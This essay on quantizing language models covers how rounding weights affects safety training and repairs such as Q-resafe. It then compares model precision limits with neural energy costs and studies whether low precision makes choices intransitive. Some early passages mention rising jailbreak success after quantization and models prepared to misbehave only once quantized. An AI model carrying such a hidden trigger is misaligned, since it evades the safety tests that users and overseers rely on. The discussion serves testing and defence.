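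Q-resafe instead repairs the model after quantization. Chen and colleagues use the original model to help build training examples, then train the quantized model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones. They update only the weights that seem most important for safety, to avoid harming the model's other abilities. They report that the repaired model is about as safe as the original.

Fine-tuning a model for a special purpose can weaken its safety training, and *Q-realign* (2026) uses quantization to repair that damage. The method adjusts each layer's quantization settings to restore the separation in the activations that safe behaviour depends on. It took less than 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on a single consumer graphics card. Because the damage came from fine-tuning, the method's success doesn't show that quantization alone would have made the model unsafe.

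A developer could also make the original model more robust. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) treats quantization as one of several ordinary disturbances that can weaken safety training, along with hardware faults and random changes to the weights. It proposes a different way of optimizing the model so that its safety survives them.

### Testing the version that people use

Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, because none of the 8-bit copies showed a significant shift after correction for multiple tests. At 4 bits, Kaya advises comparing each copy with its original on the same prompts. The results above suggest that these prompts should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and requests in every language the model will serve. Testing only the original wouldn't be enough, because someone can prepare a model to misbehave only after quantization.

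Kadadekar proposes a first check that needs fewer resources. In the dangerous versions, refusals no longer opened with the same few stock phrases, and they grew longer and more varied. A score based on these changes flagged all ten cases in the table and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized versions. But Kadadekar chose and tuned the score on the same 45 versions, so it would need recalibrating elsewhere, and a good result doesn't show that a model is safe.

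These studies tested models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, nearly all quantized after training. Kharinaev and colleagues list earlier tests on models with about 70 billion parameters, but those used multiple-choice questions. None of these tests shows how safety holds up in much larger models such as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, whose developers trained them with 4-bit rounding.

Such training has a safety advantage because the model can learn to refuse with the rounded weights, and the developer can test the same weights that users will get. But it preserves refusals only if it rewards them. LLM-QAT also trains with rounding in place, but when its ten training examples were harmless and taught nothing about refusing, the success rate of attacks on Llama-2 still rose from 0.3 to 16.9 per cent. And if a host converts the finished weights to another format or runs them with less precise activations,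 the developer's safety tests no longer cover exactly what users get.

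## Does cost pressure give AI the capacity limits of a brain?

When a provider serves a model at four bits, it accepts some changed answers in exchange for lower costs. Nervous systems make a similar trade, because neurons use energy to send precise signals. But two systems can both economize without having the same kind of limit. A capacity limit counts as brain-like here if it has four features:

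1. Each extra bit has a price.
2. The total budget binds, so precision spent in one place leaves less for something else.
3. Error builds up along the chain of processing.
4. The system gives most of its precision to the inputs it expects.

### The price of a bit

Neurons use ATP, the molecule that fuels cells, to send signals. Based on measurements from the blowfly's retina, sending one bit across a single chemical synapse (a junction between two neurons) takes about 10,000 ATP molecules, and encoding it in a whole cell as a voltage or as spikes takes 1 million to 10 million. Schreiber, Machens and colleagues (2002) give a higher figure for the synapse, more than 100,000. Even the lower synapse figure is several orders of magnitude above the physical minimum.

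In *Path Integral Control and Bounded Rationality*, Braun, Ortega and colleagues consider a device that measures a quantity with random error. Cutting the variance of the error by a factor of k takes work proportional to log k, so each halving of the typical error takes the same work. Perfect precision would take infinite work, so some error always remains.

Gaining precision by averaging takes many more components than adding digits does. If a neuron averages independent noisy channels, each further bit of precision requires four times as many channels, so eight more bits would take about 65,000 times as many. A computer that goes from 8 bits to 16 only doubles its storage and roughly quadruples its multiplying circuits, which is consistent with von Neumann's argument.

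The blowfly measurements also suggest that weak, low-capacity pathways use less energy per bit of information than strong ones, which favours spreading a message over many weak pathways. A developer who gives each weight fewer bits and uses the freed memory to add more weights ends up with a similar design.

Nervous systems and AI systems both handle information more efficiently when they are busier. *Fly photoreceptors demonstrate energy-information trade-offs in neural coding* reports that a light-sensing cell in the dark already uses about 20 per cent of its maximum energy. The energy per bit therefore falls as the cell transmits more, much as a provider's cost per token falls when one read of the weights serves a whole batch of users.

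On chips, the arithmetic saved by lowering precision also comes in steps. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) describes software for ternary models, whose weights can take only three values. Two bits are enough for such a weight, but the software uses eight because the processor's multiplication instructions operate on 8-bit integers. (The paper also reports 556 megabytes for 2 billion weights, or about 2.2 bits each, so the eight bits may apply only during the calculation.) On hardware like this, a provider that cuts a weight from four bits to three may save memory but no arithmetic.

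### A budget that binds

The adult human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest. The neurobiologist Simon Laughlin writes in lecture slides that "energy usage limits representational capacity". A person facing a hard decision can concentrate, but can't double the brain's energy supply.

A provider can rent more chips, but its budget still constrains it because those chips have other uses. Even while the company tries to save every bit, a model could have far more precision than it needs. Whether the budget also limits the model depends on how much of its storage capacity the model uses.

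### Bits per synapse and bits per parameter

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how precisely a brain sets its synapses. They used electron microscopy to reconstruct tiny pieces of rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory. In 17 cases, one nerve fibre formed two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair had received the same signals, so any difference in their size indicated how imprecisely the brain had set them.

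The pairs were nearly identical, with a typical variation of 8.3 per cent of their size. Across the whole sample, the largest synapses were about 60 times the size of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues counted two sizes as distinguishable if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69 per cent of the time, which makes neighbouring sizes about 17 per cent apart:

number of sizes = log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26

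Twenty-six sizes can encode 4.7 bits. The steps between sizes grow in proportion to size, as they roughly do in a floating-point format. Bartol and colleagues call this "non-uniform quantization".

A synapse is much less precise in use than in storage. It often releases no signal when a spike arrives. If it responds to one spike in ten, a neuron needs about 1,300 spikes to estimate the synapse's strength to within 8.3 per cent, which takes around 22 minutes at one spike a second. Bartol and colleagues suggest that this unreliability may save energy, since only the stored size has to stay stable. A 4-bit weight can take fewer values than a synapse, but a chip reads the same value every time.

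Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured model capacity another way. They invented people, gave each one facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and trained models on their short biographies. Because they chose the facts at random, they knew how much information each fact contained. A birth date had 12 × 28 × 200 possible values, or about 16 bits. A model that predicts the date with certainty has stored all 16 bits, while one that narrows it down to two equally likely dates has stored 15.

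The models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when trained on each fact 100 times. Rounding the finished models to 8 bits with GPTQ made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits lowered the maximum to 0.7 bits per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts per layer kept most of their capacity, although they used only 8.8 per cent of their parameters for each token, so capacity depends mainly on how many parameters a model stores.

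Allen-Zhu and Li suspected that good 4-bit models would need training with the rounding in place. Paudel and Sheshappanavar tested this in *Linger and Lose* (2026) on models with up to 50 million parameters. The table gives bits of knowledge per parameter for the model labelled 25 million. The usual schedule gradually reduces the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. The short cooldown keeps the rate high for 90 per cent of training, then lowers it quickly.

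| Bits per weight | Trained with rounding, usual schedule | Trained with rounding, short cooldown | Rounded afterwards with GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (no rounding) | 1.72 | 1.64 | – |
| 8 | 1.59 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1.6 (ternary) | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0 |

Training at 4 bits preserved most of the capacity that rounding after training destroyed. The GPTQ figure of 0.14 is far below the 0.7 that Allen-Zhu and Li found, perhaps because the two teams used different quantization settings.

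Dividing the best trained result in each row by the number of bits gives the knowledge stored per bit of memory. It is about 0.11 at 16 bits, 0.21 at 8, 0.31 at 4, 0.30 at 3 and 0.26 for ternary weights. These figures are rough because they ignore scale factors and a few layers that stayed at 4 bits throughout. Still, they agree with the results on memory-matched models, which also gained most of their advantage by 4 bits.

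Some of the loss at very low precision came from unstable training. The ternary models learned many facts, then seemed to lose most of them. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced this collapse to the birth month, which the models never learned to predict. The output weights for the months kept growing, and the models assigned extremely high probabilities to wrong months. When the month could be worked out from the person's first name, the collapse didn't occur. The models' other predictions hardly changed during a collapse, so Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge was lost. Even with the short cooldown, the ternary models stored only about a quarter as much as the 16-bit ones, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar don't explain the remaining gap.

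In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues used random strings instead of biographies. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. To measure memorization, they calculated how much shorter each 704-bit string became when compressed with the model's predictions. Small models trained at 16-bit precision stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised this only to 3.83. These are lower bounds, because a better training method might store more.

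No single storage capacity in bits per parameter applies to all models and data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes these two sets of experiments as a range of 2 to 4 bits, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits per parameter with random labels and a different family of models.

The estimates suggest that capacity does limit large models. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model could memorize about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much. In their experiments on ordinary text, models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity and then relied more on general patterns, so a storage limit affects what a model learns as well as how much.

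The synapse's 4.7 bits aren't comparable to a parameter's 2 or 3.6, because the synapse figure is based on how many sizes an observer with a microscope could tell apart, while the parameter figures measure information that researchers recovered from a whole model's predictions. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* explains that counting a synapse's possible states gives only an upper bound, and that a network may be able to store and retrieve much less. The 4.7 bits are more comparable to the width of a number format, such as the 4 bits of E2M1. Nobody has measured how many facts a brain holds per synapse in the way that Allen-Zhu and Li did for models.

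### Error along the chain

In a brain, each synapse that a signal crosses can add random error. Rounding errors in a model also pass from one layer to the next. If 60 layers each added an independent error of the same size and passed on earlier errors unchanged, the total error would typically be about eight times the error from one layer. Real layers can also amplify or shrink the errors they receive.

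But small errors can disappear when a model picks a token, because they don't change which token scores highest unless another has nearly the same score. Digital circuits stay reliable in a similar way, by restoring each slightly distorted signal to a clean 0 or 1.

The key-value cache bypasses this safeguard because it carries inexact numbers forward from earlier tokens even when the words are right. A recurrent state does too, and simple 4-bit rounding of it ruined one model's maths answers. In the customer service tests by Jang and colleagues, the quantized agent's rate of stray calls didn't rise steadily as the conversation went on. Deployed AI therefore has this feature within each token's computation and in the numbers it keeps between tokens, but long tasks don't always make it worse.

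### Precision for expected inputs

A neuron can produce only a limited range of responses. According to the efficient-coding account in neuroscience, it should devote most of that range to the inputs it meets most often. If the noise is the same at every response level, the best response to an input of strength s is

f(s) = R · ∫ p(u) du

where R is the largest response, p(u) is how common an input of strength u is, and the integral covers all strengths up to s. If 40 per cent of the contrasts that an animal sees fall within a narrow band, 40 per cent of the response range should cover that band. Some large cells in the blowfly's eye respond to contrast in roughly this way.

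When the animal moves from shade into sunlight, the neuron's most common inputs change, so it has to shift or stretch its response curve. This is context-dependent gain, and Laughlin includes such adaptation among the brain's energy-saving designs.

Engineers also match precision to expected inputs, as when they choose the calibration text for GPTQ and AWQ. *Scaling Post-Training Ternarisation to Qwen3-8B* (2026) describes a method that gives every weight one ternary value and gives the most important weights a second. If f is the fraction that gets a second value, the average number of bits per weight is

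(1 + f) · log₂ 3

The paper reports an average of about 1.64 bits, so only about 3.5 per cent of the weights get the extra precision.

Quantization can make a model handle unusual inputs worse even if nobody decides to give those inputs less precision. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) finds that heavily quantized small models still write rare words that they can no longer define. It proposes that models store rarely seen knowledge with less redundancy, so rounding damages it more easily. Allen-Zhu and Li's result for facts seen only 100 times fits this idea, but they didn't test whether rounding harms those facts more.

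Neurons keep adapting while in use. In most quantized models, engineers allocate precision among the weights once, before deployment. Only the scale factors for activations and cache entries adjust to the current input.

### Scale factors and neural normalization

Those scale factors resemble two ways in which neurons may adjust to context. In range normalization, a neuron stretches or compresses its response to fit the gap between the smallest and largest values present. In divisive normalization, it divides each value by the total of the values around it:

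rᵢ = R · vᵢ / (c + Σ vⱼ)

Here vᵢ is one value, rᵢ is the response to it, and c is a constant that matters mostly when all the values are small.

Suppose three options are worth 3, 4 and 6, R is 100 spikes a second and c is 7. The first two options produce responses of 15 and 20 spikes a second. If the third option is worth 40 instead of 6, those responses fall to about 5.6 and 7.4. If the comparison has a random error of 3 spikes a second, the chance of ranking the first two correctly falls from about 95 to 73 per cent.

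An E2M1 block with an exact scale factor loses the same distinction. It can store 3, 4 and 6 exactly, but when 40 replaces 6, both 3 and 4 come back as 3.33. In each case, fitting a large value into a limited range blurs the difference between two small values. This parallel is an inference from the formulas, and it doesn't show that quantized models develop the same habits as people.

The two systems also differ in important ways. The neuron still responds slightly more strongly to the better option, so averaging over time can recover a difference that the block has erased. In other cases, rounding exaggerates a small difference instead of blurring it. The chip also multiplies by the scale factor again afterwards, so later layers receive values of about the original size, whereas later neurons receive the reduced responses.

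Some operations in language models resemble divisive normalization more closely than quantization does. Attention divides each exponentiated score by the sum of all of them, and between layers, many models divide each list of activations by its root mean square. These operations don't depend on quantization, since models perform them at 32 bits as well as at 4.

### A formula for priced information

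Economists and computer scientists use the term bounded rationality for decision-making with limited resources. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, give it a precise form. An agent starts with a default policy Q, which assigns a probability to each option, and chooses a new policy P to maximize

Σ P(x) · U(x) − (1/α) · Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far P has moved from Q. The agent pays 1/α for each unit of that divergence, so a high α means that information is cheap. (Braun and colleagues use α for the price itself, so the numbers run the other way in their paper.) The best policy is

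P(x) ∝ Q(x) · e^(α · U(x))

For example, suppose two options have utilities of 1 and 0, and the default is to pick each half the time. When α is 1, the best policy picks the better option 73 per cent of the time and is worth 0.62 after subtracting the information cost. Always picking the better option would be worth only 0.31. When α is 5, the best policy picks the better option more than 99 per cent of the time. When the default treats the options equally, this is the choice rule Juechems and colleagues used, with 1/α in place of the noise σ.

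If a provider measured utility in dollars, 1/α would be the price of moving the system's choices one unit away from its default. The price would rise when chips were scarce. But a provider couldn't work out this price from its bills, because it pays for memory, data movement and arithmetic. If a 16-bit model and its 4-bit copy chose every option with the same probability, they would have the same information cost under the formula, although the 16-bit model would need about four times as much memory.

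The two kinds of cost also grow at different rates. Ortega and colleagues derive their measure from an agent that draws options at random until it finds an acceptable one. If this takes N draws on average, the information cost is (1/α) · log N, so going from 10 draws to 100 adds only as much as going from 1 to 10. A provider that generates 100 answers and keeps the best pays for all 100, which is about ten times what it would pay for 10.

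The theory fits AI better on who makes the tradeoff. Ortega and colleagues argue that an agent can't fully account for the resources its own thinking uses, because working that out takes more thinking, which also uses resources. They instead describe an agent that tries to maximize utility until it runs out of resources. An outside observer would see a compromise between utility and resource use. Similarly, a quantized model computes with whatever precision its provider has already chosen.

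### What a provider can change

A brain can pay more attention to one problem, but it can't replace its synapses to solve it. The low precision of a deployed model is a default for ordinary traffic, and a company can often raise it where a mistake would be serious, unless the model never had more precise weights. The company can keep an 8-bit copy of the model for important requests or raise the precision of a single layer, as NVIDIA did in its 4-bit training.

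Digital storage doesn't decay either. A model file can sit on a disk for ten years, and an exact copy will still behave the same way on the same software. Synapses change with use, and Bartol and colleagues conclude that a synapse has to average its activity over minutes to keep its size so precise. A host that deletes the 16-bit weights can usually download them again, but a brain has no backup to restore from.

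A digital agent also doesn't have to rely on its weights alone for accuracy. A model that needs to add up a hundred prices can write a short program that adds them exactly, however coarse the model's weights are. It can also spend more tokens on reasoning and check its own work. People use calculators and paper too, but much more slowly, and software agents often have such tools available at every step. These methods add to the cost of running the model, and they don't always work. Extra reasoning may repeat a fixed rounding error, and a calculator will give the wrong answer if the model enters the wrong numbers.

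The most important difference may be that an animal uses its own energy for neural precision, whereas a provider pays for a model's. An animal that wastes energy on precision has less left for finding food and raising young. Because the same animal uses the energy and benefits from the precision, evolution can balance the two. When a provider cuts a model from 8 bits to 4, the provider saves money, the user gets any worse answers, and the model gains nothing. Competition gives the provider some reason to care about those answers, but only if users notice the difference. Quantization-aware training leaves this separation in place, because it adjusts the weights to a precision the developer has already fixed. It doesn't normally penalize the model for using more bits or let the number of bits increase during training.

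### What happens when hardware gets cheaper

When the model and task stay the same, cheaper hardware eases the limit that cost puts on precision. A company that could once afford to run a model only at 4 bits can later run it at 8 or 16, if the more precise weights exist.

Developers of the largest models seem to use much of the memory saved by lower precision to add parameters. DeepSeek R1 takes up about 670 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter and would take up about 360 at 4.25. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 4-bit experts but more than twice as many parameters, so it needs at least 850 gigabytes. Kimi K3 needs about 1,500 gigabytes even at 4.25 bits for every weight.

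Three models from two companies don't establish a trend, and the developers had other reasons to build bigger models. But the choice makes sense given the experiments on capacity. In Morris and colleagues' tests, going from 16 bits to 32 raised the amount stored per parameter by about 9 per cent, whereas doubling the number of parameters roughly doubles the total amount stored. As long as making models larger keeps improving them, a developer with twice the memory has little reason to use it for more precise weights.

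Low precision outlasts the shortage that first caused it because companies prefer to spend their money on something else. This makes the limit less like the brain's, because the brain's energy supply stays roughly fixed throughout adult life, while a provider's budget can grow every year.

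## Does low precision make inconsistent choice likelier or more sensible?

If providers will keep precision low even as hardware improves, it matters what low precision does to a model's choices. Quantization might make those choices less coherent, and a quantized model might also do better by choosing incoherently. One claim can be true without the other. For example, a 4-bit model could make cyclic choices more often than its 16-bit original and gain nothing from them.

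### How transitive are language models?

Studies of transitivity in language models reach very different conclusions, partly because they use different tests. Some use weak stochastic transitivity, which depends only on majority choices, or the triangle test, which allows for a mixture of rankings. Strong stochastic transitivity is stricter than both. It requires that if a model usually picks A over B and B over C, its rate of picking A over C is at least as high as the higher of those two rates. The table applies the three tests to four invented sets of rates.

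| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Only the last row contains a cycle.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, report the most favourable results. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk, and to answer with a single letter. When a model chose A over B and B over C, they checked whether it also chose A over C. A model answering at random would pass half the time. Eleven of the models passed at least 95.7 per cent of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku passed 85.7 per cent. (The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but its results include the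 lower one.) Because the portfolios had only two attributes, one could beat another on most attributes only by beating it on both. These choices therefore couldn't produce the frequent-winner cycle that Tsetsos and colleagues built into their experiments, though other cycles were possible.

The same models did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both others on return and risk, then measured how much the odds between the original two changed. Their index is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they triple or fall to a third. It ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, a fifteenfold change in the odds. The third portfolio mostly changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, so it would change which one the model preferred only when the two were close.

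*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* also found few violations. It tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on sets of five gambles, some of them from classic experiments on people, in six wordings. Of 600 statistical tests, 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture of rankings and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 involved versions fine-tuned for chat or instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Some of the other 589 tests were inconclusive, so not all of them are evidence of transitivity.

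In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare every pair among 50 items in tasks such as picking the funnier joke, the larger city or the person a runaway car should hit. For each model, they estimated the choices that a single ranking with independent random noise would produce and simulated them 1,000 times. The real models violated strong stochastic transitivity more than the simulations did in all 27 combinations of model and task that the paper lists, even with the wording and order of the question held fixed.

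Some of these violations are cycles. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. But a model can fail this test without a cycle, as in the second row of the table. The size of the excess also varied widely. On average, the third choice rate fell short by an extra 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations.

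Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several transitive rankings. A mixture of up to five rankings usually predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking did. But this doesn't explain the choices of Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, where the fitted mixture contained only one ranking and the model still violated transitivity more than independent noise would predict. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could also cause the violations.

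Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for a mixture of rankings. They asked five models which of two acts was morally worse, where each act violated a different one of seven principles, such as loyalty or fairness. Testing each model at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders gave 60 sets of 21 comparisons. Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 sets, and a mixture of rankings fitted 13. The model followed a single ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 in every comparison in only 8 sets.

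A single cycle among the seven principles fails the whole set, so a 60 per cent pass rate is better than it looks next to the portfolio results. If a model's majority choices were random, only about one set in 400 would pass, so these models' choices had a good deal of structure. But much of that structure depended on which act came first. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 cases.

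Averaging a model's choices hides this inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over severity and order, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test, but three of those four had an averaged ranking that matched none of their individual sets. The portfolio and gamble studies combined the two orders before testing transitivity, which probably explains part of their better results. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also found that models with a strong position bias were more likely to cycle. Across its 20 models, cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 on one set of questions. On another set, the correlation was only −0.25 once the most position-biased models were left out.

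### Changing only the precision

None of these studies varied precision, and there seems to be no published study that counts cycles in one model at several precisions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was released with 4-bit expert weights, had the smallest excess of violations among the seven models on the moral dilemmas. Four-bit weights therefore don't necessarily make a model unusually intransitive, but the models differ in too many other ways to conclude more from comparing them.

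The closest study tests a different kind of coherence. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, rounded the weights of two small Qwen3 models and gave them 1,200 multiple-choice questions with the options in eight orders. A coherent model would pick the same option wherever it appeared in the list. The table shows how often a model chose differently under two orders. Random guessing would give 75 per cent.

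| | 16 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters: accuracy | 49.4% | 48.7% | 51.2% | 35.1% | 25.4% |
| Different choice in another order | 42% | 43% | 40% | 64% | 75% |
| 1.7 billion parameters: accuracy | 67.4% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 61.8% | 26.6% |
| Different choice in another order | 28% | 29% | 26% | 34% | 73% |

Reducing precision to as low as 6 bits had very little effect. At 4 bits, both models became less consistent, and at 3 they were close to guessing. But a model can also become less consistent because it knows fewer answers. When Khan and colleagues simulated models that lost the same accuracy through independent random errors, those models changed their choices about 5 points more often than the real 4-bit ones. On this evidence, the loss of ability is enough to explain the extra changes.

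It doesn't explain a growing preference for particular positions. The smaller model's bias toward certain answer letters rose from 0.15 to 0.53 at 4 bits, on a scale where 0 means equal use of all four letters. Random noise of the same size gave 0.15 in one draw and 0.37 in another, so the study doesn't show whether rounding is worse than other damage. The questions on which a model's answers varied also differed between noisy copies, with a correlation of 0.15 between two draws. As with the panda preference, the effect depends on which errors occur as well as on their size.

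These are very small models, quantized with the simplest method. More careful rounding would probably do less harm at 4 bits.

### Flipped decisions without cycles

A quantized model can reverse many of its decisions and remain perfectly coherent. One example is the reward model, which developers use to score a language model's replies, either to train the language model or to pick the best of several attempts. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) quantized reward models to 4 bits and tested them on 2,985 pairs of replies. Quantization reversed between 1.1 and 12.3 per cent of the decisions.

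They modelled rounding as random error in the difference between two scores. If the original difference is m and the error has a standard deviation of σ, then

probability of a flip = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x. A difference of one σ should flip about 16 per cent of the time and a difference of two σ about 2 per cent. This fits the general pattern, although it predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of model and quantization method that they tested with separate scores. At least 89 per cent of the flips occurred where the original difference was below two σ.

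None of those flips can create a cycle as long as the 4-bit model gives the same reply the same score each time. A reward model of this kind scores each reply separately, and numerical scores always form a transitive ranking, so the 4-bit model has only switched to another transitive ranking. Adding a third reply can't change the order of the first two either.

A judge that reads both replies together and names the better one has no such protection. If it should favour A over B and B over C by one σ each, and A over C by two, and rounding shifts each comparison independently, the formula gives about a 4 per cent chance of a cycle. Because rounding error repeats, a judge with a cycle would give the same cyclic answers every time. It would violate weak stochastic transitivity because of a few fixed mistakes, without following any policy.

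The formula is only a rough guide for such judges. Shewale and colleagues tested three. One, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, reversed 37.6 per cent of its decisions with simple 4-bit rounding, whereas the formula predicted 23.6 per cent. It sometimes reversed decisions in which the options had been three to five σ apart, which random error of that size should almost never do.

### The missing experiment

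A test of whether low precision causes cycles would need to compare copies of one open model at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. It would need at least two quantization methods, because the panda preference rose with one 4-bit method and fell with another. Adding shuffled errors of the same size to other 16-bit copies would show whether rounding itself matters.

Each copy would choose among triples of job candidates or holidays with equal total scores, arranged in a cycle so that each option beats the next on two of three attributes. It would also choose from ordinary triples with a clear best option, and from pairs with and without a decoy that is worse than both. Some decoys should have one very large value on an unimportant attribute, to test whether scale factors blur small differences, as normalization can in neurons.

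Every pair should appear in both orders, and the analysis should test each order separately before combining them. Each comparison should also be repeated, as *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) shows. When two GPT models scored the replies in each pair separately, the average gap was less than 0.4 points out of 10. The same models still picked a winner when asked to, but on many nearly tied pairs the winner changed when the question was repeated. With 162 independent runs per pair, as in the job-candidate experiment, a true rate of 0.6 would typically produce an estimate about two and a half standard errors above one half.

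The direction of the cycles would be the most informative result. Fixed mistakes should produce cycles in either direction, with a different set in each copy. Selective integration predicts that cycles will consistently run toward the option that wins more attributes, across copies. Researchers could also quantize one part of the model at a time, since rounding a single late layer can alter a preference. Masud and Shefa found that rounding only the output layer to 3 bits lowered the students' preference for pandas from about 54 per cent to about 41, but left the base model's almost unchanged.

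That experiment would answer only the first question. Answering the second would require training two copies of the same model on the same choices, one with rounding and one without. Buchanan and Foster have shown that training can shape this kind of choice. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward two levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched both. But they set a target probability for each choice, whereas a test of selective integration would have to reward the model only for picking the better option and let it learn its own policy.

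### Do the four conditions hold?

The argument that inconsistency can be worthwhile holds only if there is late noise that averaging doesn't remove, removing it by other means would take too many resources, and it was present while the policy was developing.

The results for reward models partly satisfy the first condition. Errors from all over the network reached the final comparison and acted roughly like noise in the difference between two totals. But we can't tell from the scores whether the errors entered before or after the model weighed a reply's qualities. Late noise favours selective integration, while early noise favours counting everything in full. Rounding happens at every layer, so a quantized model probably has both kinds of noise, in unknown proportions.

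Rounding meets the second condition better than brain noise does, because repeating an identical computation repeats the error. Averaging over slightly different inputs does help, though. When Khan and colleagues averaged the smaller model's answers over four orders of the options, its accuracy at 4 bits rose from 35.1 to 47.8 per cent. At 16 bits it rose less, from 49.4 to 54.8 per cent. Part of the damage therefore varied with the order of the options, and averaging removed some of it.

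In the same study, four passes at 4 bits read slightly more weight data than one pass at 16 bits. A single pass at 6 bits read well under half as much as those four passes and scored 51.2 per cent, so adding two bits required less data and was more accurate than averaging. The only advantage of a selective policy here is that it would need no extra passes. The choice is then between a policy that sometimes picks the wrong option and moving to 6 bits, which reads about 47 per cent more weight data per pass. A provider might find that increase too expensive across all its traffic, so the third condition can hold for a whole service even when it fails for an important decision.

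Using a larger model is another coherent remedy. In the Qwen3 reward models that Shewale and colleagues tested, the share of decisions within two σ of a tie fell from 24.9 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0 per cent at 8 billion. The larger models left a wider gap between good and bad replies relative to their rounding error, so they had less late noise to compensate for. An equal increase in gain would have a similar effect for the lossless chooser.

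The fourth condition rules out most quantized models. Post-training quantization adds error after training has fixed the policy, so nothing has adjusted the model's choices to that error. If such a model starts to cycle, it is making mistakes. Tests on six reward models, each quantized in four ways, showed no sign of a benefit. In all 24 cases, more answers flipped from right to wrong than from wrong to right, though sometimes by very little (60 to 59 in one case). This is partly because models that were right at least 87 per cent of the time had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

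Training with the rounding in place could in principle be different. DeepSeek-V4 generated its practice answers with 4-bit weights, so training rewarded whatever worked at that precision. If discounting the worse value on each attribute made the rounded model choose better, training could have strengthened that discounting. But it could equally have pushed the totals further apart, moved weights away from the points where rounding changes them, or spread a comparison over more activations. Those changes would also protect a decision from rounding, but only discounting produces cycles. The biological limits on higher gain don't apply to training.

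Nobody seems to have checked which of these a model trained with rounding learns.

### A worked case

Rounding could make a selective policy advantageous. Suppose an agent adds up three attributes for each option exactly but can store each total only as the nearest multiple of 3. It chooses the option with the higher stored total, while the better option is the one with the higher true total. The selective policy discards the lower value on each attribute, which is selective integration with w = 1.

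| Options | True totals | Stored | Totals without losing values | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 3) | 7 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 5 and 3 | 6 and 3 |
| (3, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 5) | 6 and 8 | 6 and 9 | 5 and 5 | 6 and 6 |

In the first pair, the lossless agent sees a tie and has to guess. The selective agent drops 2 and 1 from the second option and 2 from the first, which widens the gap enough that rounding doesn't erase it, and the agent chooses correctly. In the second pair, the lossless agent chooses correctly, but the information the selective agent drops leaves it with a tie.

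The selective agent also chooses in a cycle among the earlier options (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2), whose totals are all 6. In each pairing, the winner scores 5 and the loser 3, which round to 6 and 3. The agent is therefore as sure of its choice between these equally good options as it was in the first pair.

Tripling every value before rounding fixes both pairs. The totals become 21 and 18 in the first and 18 and 24 in the second, all multiples of 3, so rounding leaves them unchanged. But the agent must be able to store numbers that large. The original totals need only the values 0, 3, 6 and 9, which fit in two bits. Reaching 24 in steps of 3 takes nine values, which need four bits. An agent with only two bits has to store every tripled total as 9, the largest value it can hold. Tripling also doesn't help if a scale factor grows with the values, as in most quantized formats.

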